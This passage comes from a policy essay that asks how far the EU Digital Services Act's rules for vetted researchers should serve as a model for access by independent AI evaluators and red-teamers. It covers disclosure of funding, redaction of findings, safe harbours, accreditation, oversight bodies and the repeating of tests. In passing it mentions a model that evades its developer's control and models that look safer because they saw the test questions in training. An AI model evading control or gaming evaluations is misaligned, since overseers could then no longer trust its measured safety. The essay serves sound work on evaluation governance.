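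An AI register should also cover refusals and what happened after approval. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics access to AI, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Nine stated who could apply, but seven reported no measure of use or results. Lavinda's own experience shows why approvals are a poor measure of access. Lavinda won a 25-seat workspace for a research team, but the university's policy required a review of even free AI tools. A request for that review produced an automatic ticket and no answer in the 18 days Lavinda recorded. One case can't show how common this is, but a register that counted only approvals would have recorded this one as a success.

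Funding disclosure lets readers allow for the influence money may have on findings. The same reasoning applies to AI, but the DSA's rule is too narrow because it covers only one project's funding and only the coordinator sees the disclosure. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe. The DSA's independence test would ignore those ties because they are not commercial.

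The remedy is to publish all of evaluators' significant funding, whatever its source, along with their shareholdings and free computing credits. Disclosure would not disqualify anyone, and nobody could then present these ties as a discovery. It might expose evaluators to more attacks, but critics already attack them using partial information.

Some interests should still disqualify a researcher. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues would apply that rule strictly to audit leaders but let other team members disclose their shares instead, since a complete ban could leave too few experts. Former employees of private companies often cannot sell their shares quickly. The case for broad disclosure is strong, but when owning shares should disqualify someone remains an open question.

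The duty to publish results needs more changes. It is meant to stop companies or funders from burying findings, which matters at least as much for AI. But it assumes that results are safe to publish, and a working method for getting weapons advice out of a model is not. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Some redactions are justified, but the company should not make the final decision on them.

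Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. For weaknesses that a developer can fix, Longpre and colleagues borrow a rule from computer security, under which researchers report a flaw at once and usually publish it after 90 days. The duty to publish is worth copying in this form, but confidence in that judgment is only moderate because nobody has yet tested how often arbitrators would side with the company.

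### Testers without a university

Affiliation is a poor way to make someone accountable for a researcher's use of an AI model. The argument for the DSA's affiliation test is that an institution can answer for the researcher and that a letter from one is quick to check. Accountability matters more with AI than with platform data, because misuse could hurt more people.

Many skilled testers work outside research organisations, so the DSA's test would exclude them. Goodfire and Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic also uses as an evaluator, would not qualify because they are companies. METR, a non-profit that exists to do research, probably would, but a freelancer who had found a dozen serious flaws would not. Only some existing AI programmes make the same mistake. In Lavinda's sample, five of the ten admitted only certain types of institution.

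An institution's name also does not show that it has accepted responsibility. In the same sample, five to seven programmes did not state who was liable for how people used the access. Lavinda gives a range because the two AI-assisted readings of the terms disagreed.

For the released product, the best substitute is a safe harbour, which protects people according to how they behave rather than where they work. Longpre and colleagues propose two commitments by developers:

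- **Legal:** the company promises not to sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its published rules.
- **Technical:** the company promises not to penalise the accounts of such researchers, and offers an independent appeal if it does so by mistake.

In return, researchers must report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and leave other people's data alone. A court or other neutral body decides afterwards whether they acted in good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved that judgement for themselves in the narrower protections they offered to security researchers. OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found its scope somewhat unclear.

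One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. This is a weak objection to the legal promise, because a criminal who broke the rules would lose the protection. It is a stronger objection to the technical promise. If a company had to leave an account open while its owner repeatedly asked about nerve agents, a judgement six months later might come too late. Longpre and colleagues accept that some research may need review in advance, and research on the most dangerous subjects clearly does.

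Brundage and colleagues support safe harbours but warn that a badly drafted one could leave neither the developer nor the tester liable for harm. They also warn that, with too little protection, evaluators might refuse to examine the riskiest systems because one lawsuit could cost far more than their fee. A company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal law. Generating certain images is a crime in some countries, even to test a filter, so governments would have to act too.

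For deeper access, accreditation should replace affiliation as the eligibility test. Brundage and colleagues propose tiers of accreditation, with specialist endorsements in fields such as biosecurity, and would let people without credentials do limited technical work on a team. They also want to train academics and graduate students as auditors, because the field is short of people. The case against copying the affiliation test is very strong for queries, and strong for deeper access too, provided that an organisation takes responsibility for any harm its testers cause.

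### One project at a time, one authority for most cases

The DSA ties each approval to one project to protect personal data. This reason mostly does not apply to testing a model, because most tests use no records about its users. The important factors are who the tester is and how much of the model they can access, and these stay the same when the research question changes.

As an exception, researchers should still have to justify each study of real conversations, including studies that use the data vetted researchers will be able to request about ChatGPT.

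Otherwise, a standing approval like the UK's researcher accreditation would suit models better than a fresh application for every project. Burnat and Davidson recommend graduated levels of trust for platform data, and *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* calls for datasets sorted by sensitivity, with standard agreements for each category. Both ideas should be easier to apply to models, because there are only a few depths of model access but a great many kinds of platform data. A new colleague who already held the right approval could join a team after a short notice to the decider.

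Cases cluster in Dublin because of a different rule, which sends each decision to the country where the platform has its EU headquarters. A single authority builds up expertise and applies the rules consistently. It would be even more useful for AI, because experts are scarce and each additional office that handles secrets increases the risk of theft.

But the same rule applied worldwide would give most decisions on frontier models to the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are based. A government in dispute with one of these companies could block evaluators or send in its own, and other countries would have to trust the result. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments share the power to appoint and remove the oversight body's board, and that its standards vary where national laws differ. This would keep the expertise in one place without giving any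 one government control.

It is also the most speculative proposal here, because the governments concerned have not yet agreed even on much less ambitious steps. The case against a single national authority is therefore moderate. A country that acts alone could at least avoid a queue like Ireland's by funding its authority according to the number of models it must cover.

### Fixed purposes and closed results

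A list of permitted purposes makes compulsory access easier to defend, because it ties each intrusion to a harm that lawmakers have named. It also discourages speculative requests. But it works only if lawmakers know roughly which harms to look for.

Less is known about the risks of AI than about those of platforms. A study of people who become dependent on a chatbot for company might not fit any of the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice always covers, although Brundage and colleagues include addiction and self-harm among the risks that auditors should examine. The DSA's list covers minors' well-being but has no obvious place for a model that evades its developer's control.

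Researchers may also narrow their questions before anyone refuses them. Longpre and colleagues describe testers who study milder flaws, for example in text rather than images, because they fear the company's reaction. A closed list would give researchers another reason to choose safe subjects.

Instead of a fixed list of purposes, the law could give examples, accept research on any serious risk to people that the applicant can explain, and forbid a few purposes outright, such as building a competing model. That would leave more to the judgement of whoever decides applications, and developers would reasonably complain about the uncertainty. The case against a fixed list is therefore moderate, and it is weakest for access to a model's internals, where a narrow purpose also limits what a thief could learn.

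Finally, the DSA stops vetted researchers from showing their data to reviewers, because every additional viewer could leak it. Repeating an experiment on a model seldom requires sharing such data. A reviewer can send the same questions to the same version of the model through the developer's service and compare the answers. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns against treating access as sufficient. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, who gives the same warning and stresses the evaluator's expertise and tests that others can repeat.

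The obstacles to checking results are different for AI. Once a developer retires a version, nobody can repeat a test on it. Test questions also need to stay secret, because a model that has seen them in training will look safer or more capable than it is. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to keep or train on test material without the evaluator's consent. They also suggest adding marked text to the questions so that evaluators can later tell whether a developer broke the promise.

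The case against copying the DSA's ban on reviewers is strong. To check a study based on queries, a reviewer needs only an account and a model version that is still available. For work on a model's internals, a second accredited evaluator could repeat the main steps under the same security rules. The developer would have one more visitor to supervise, but the public would not have to rely on a single team's findings.
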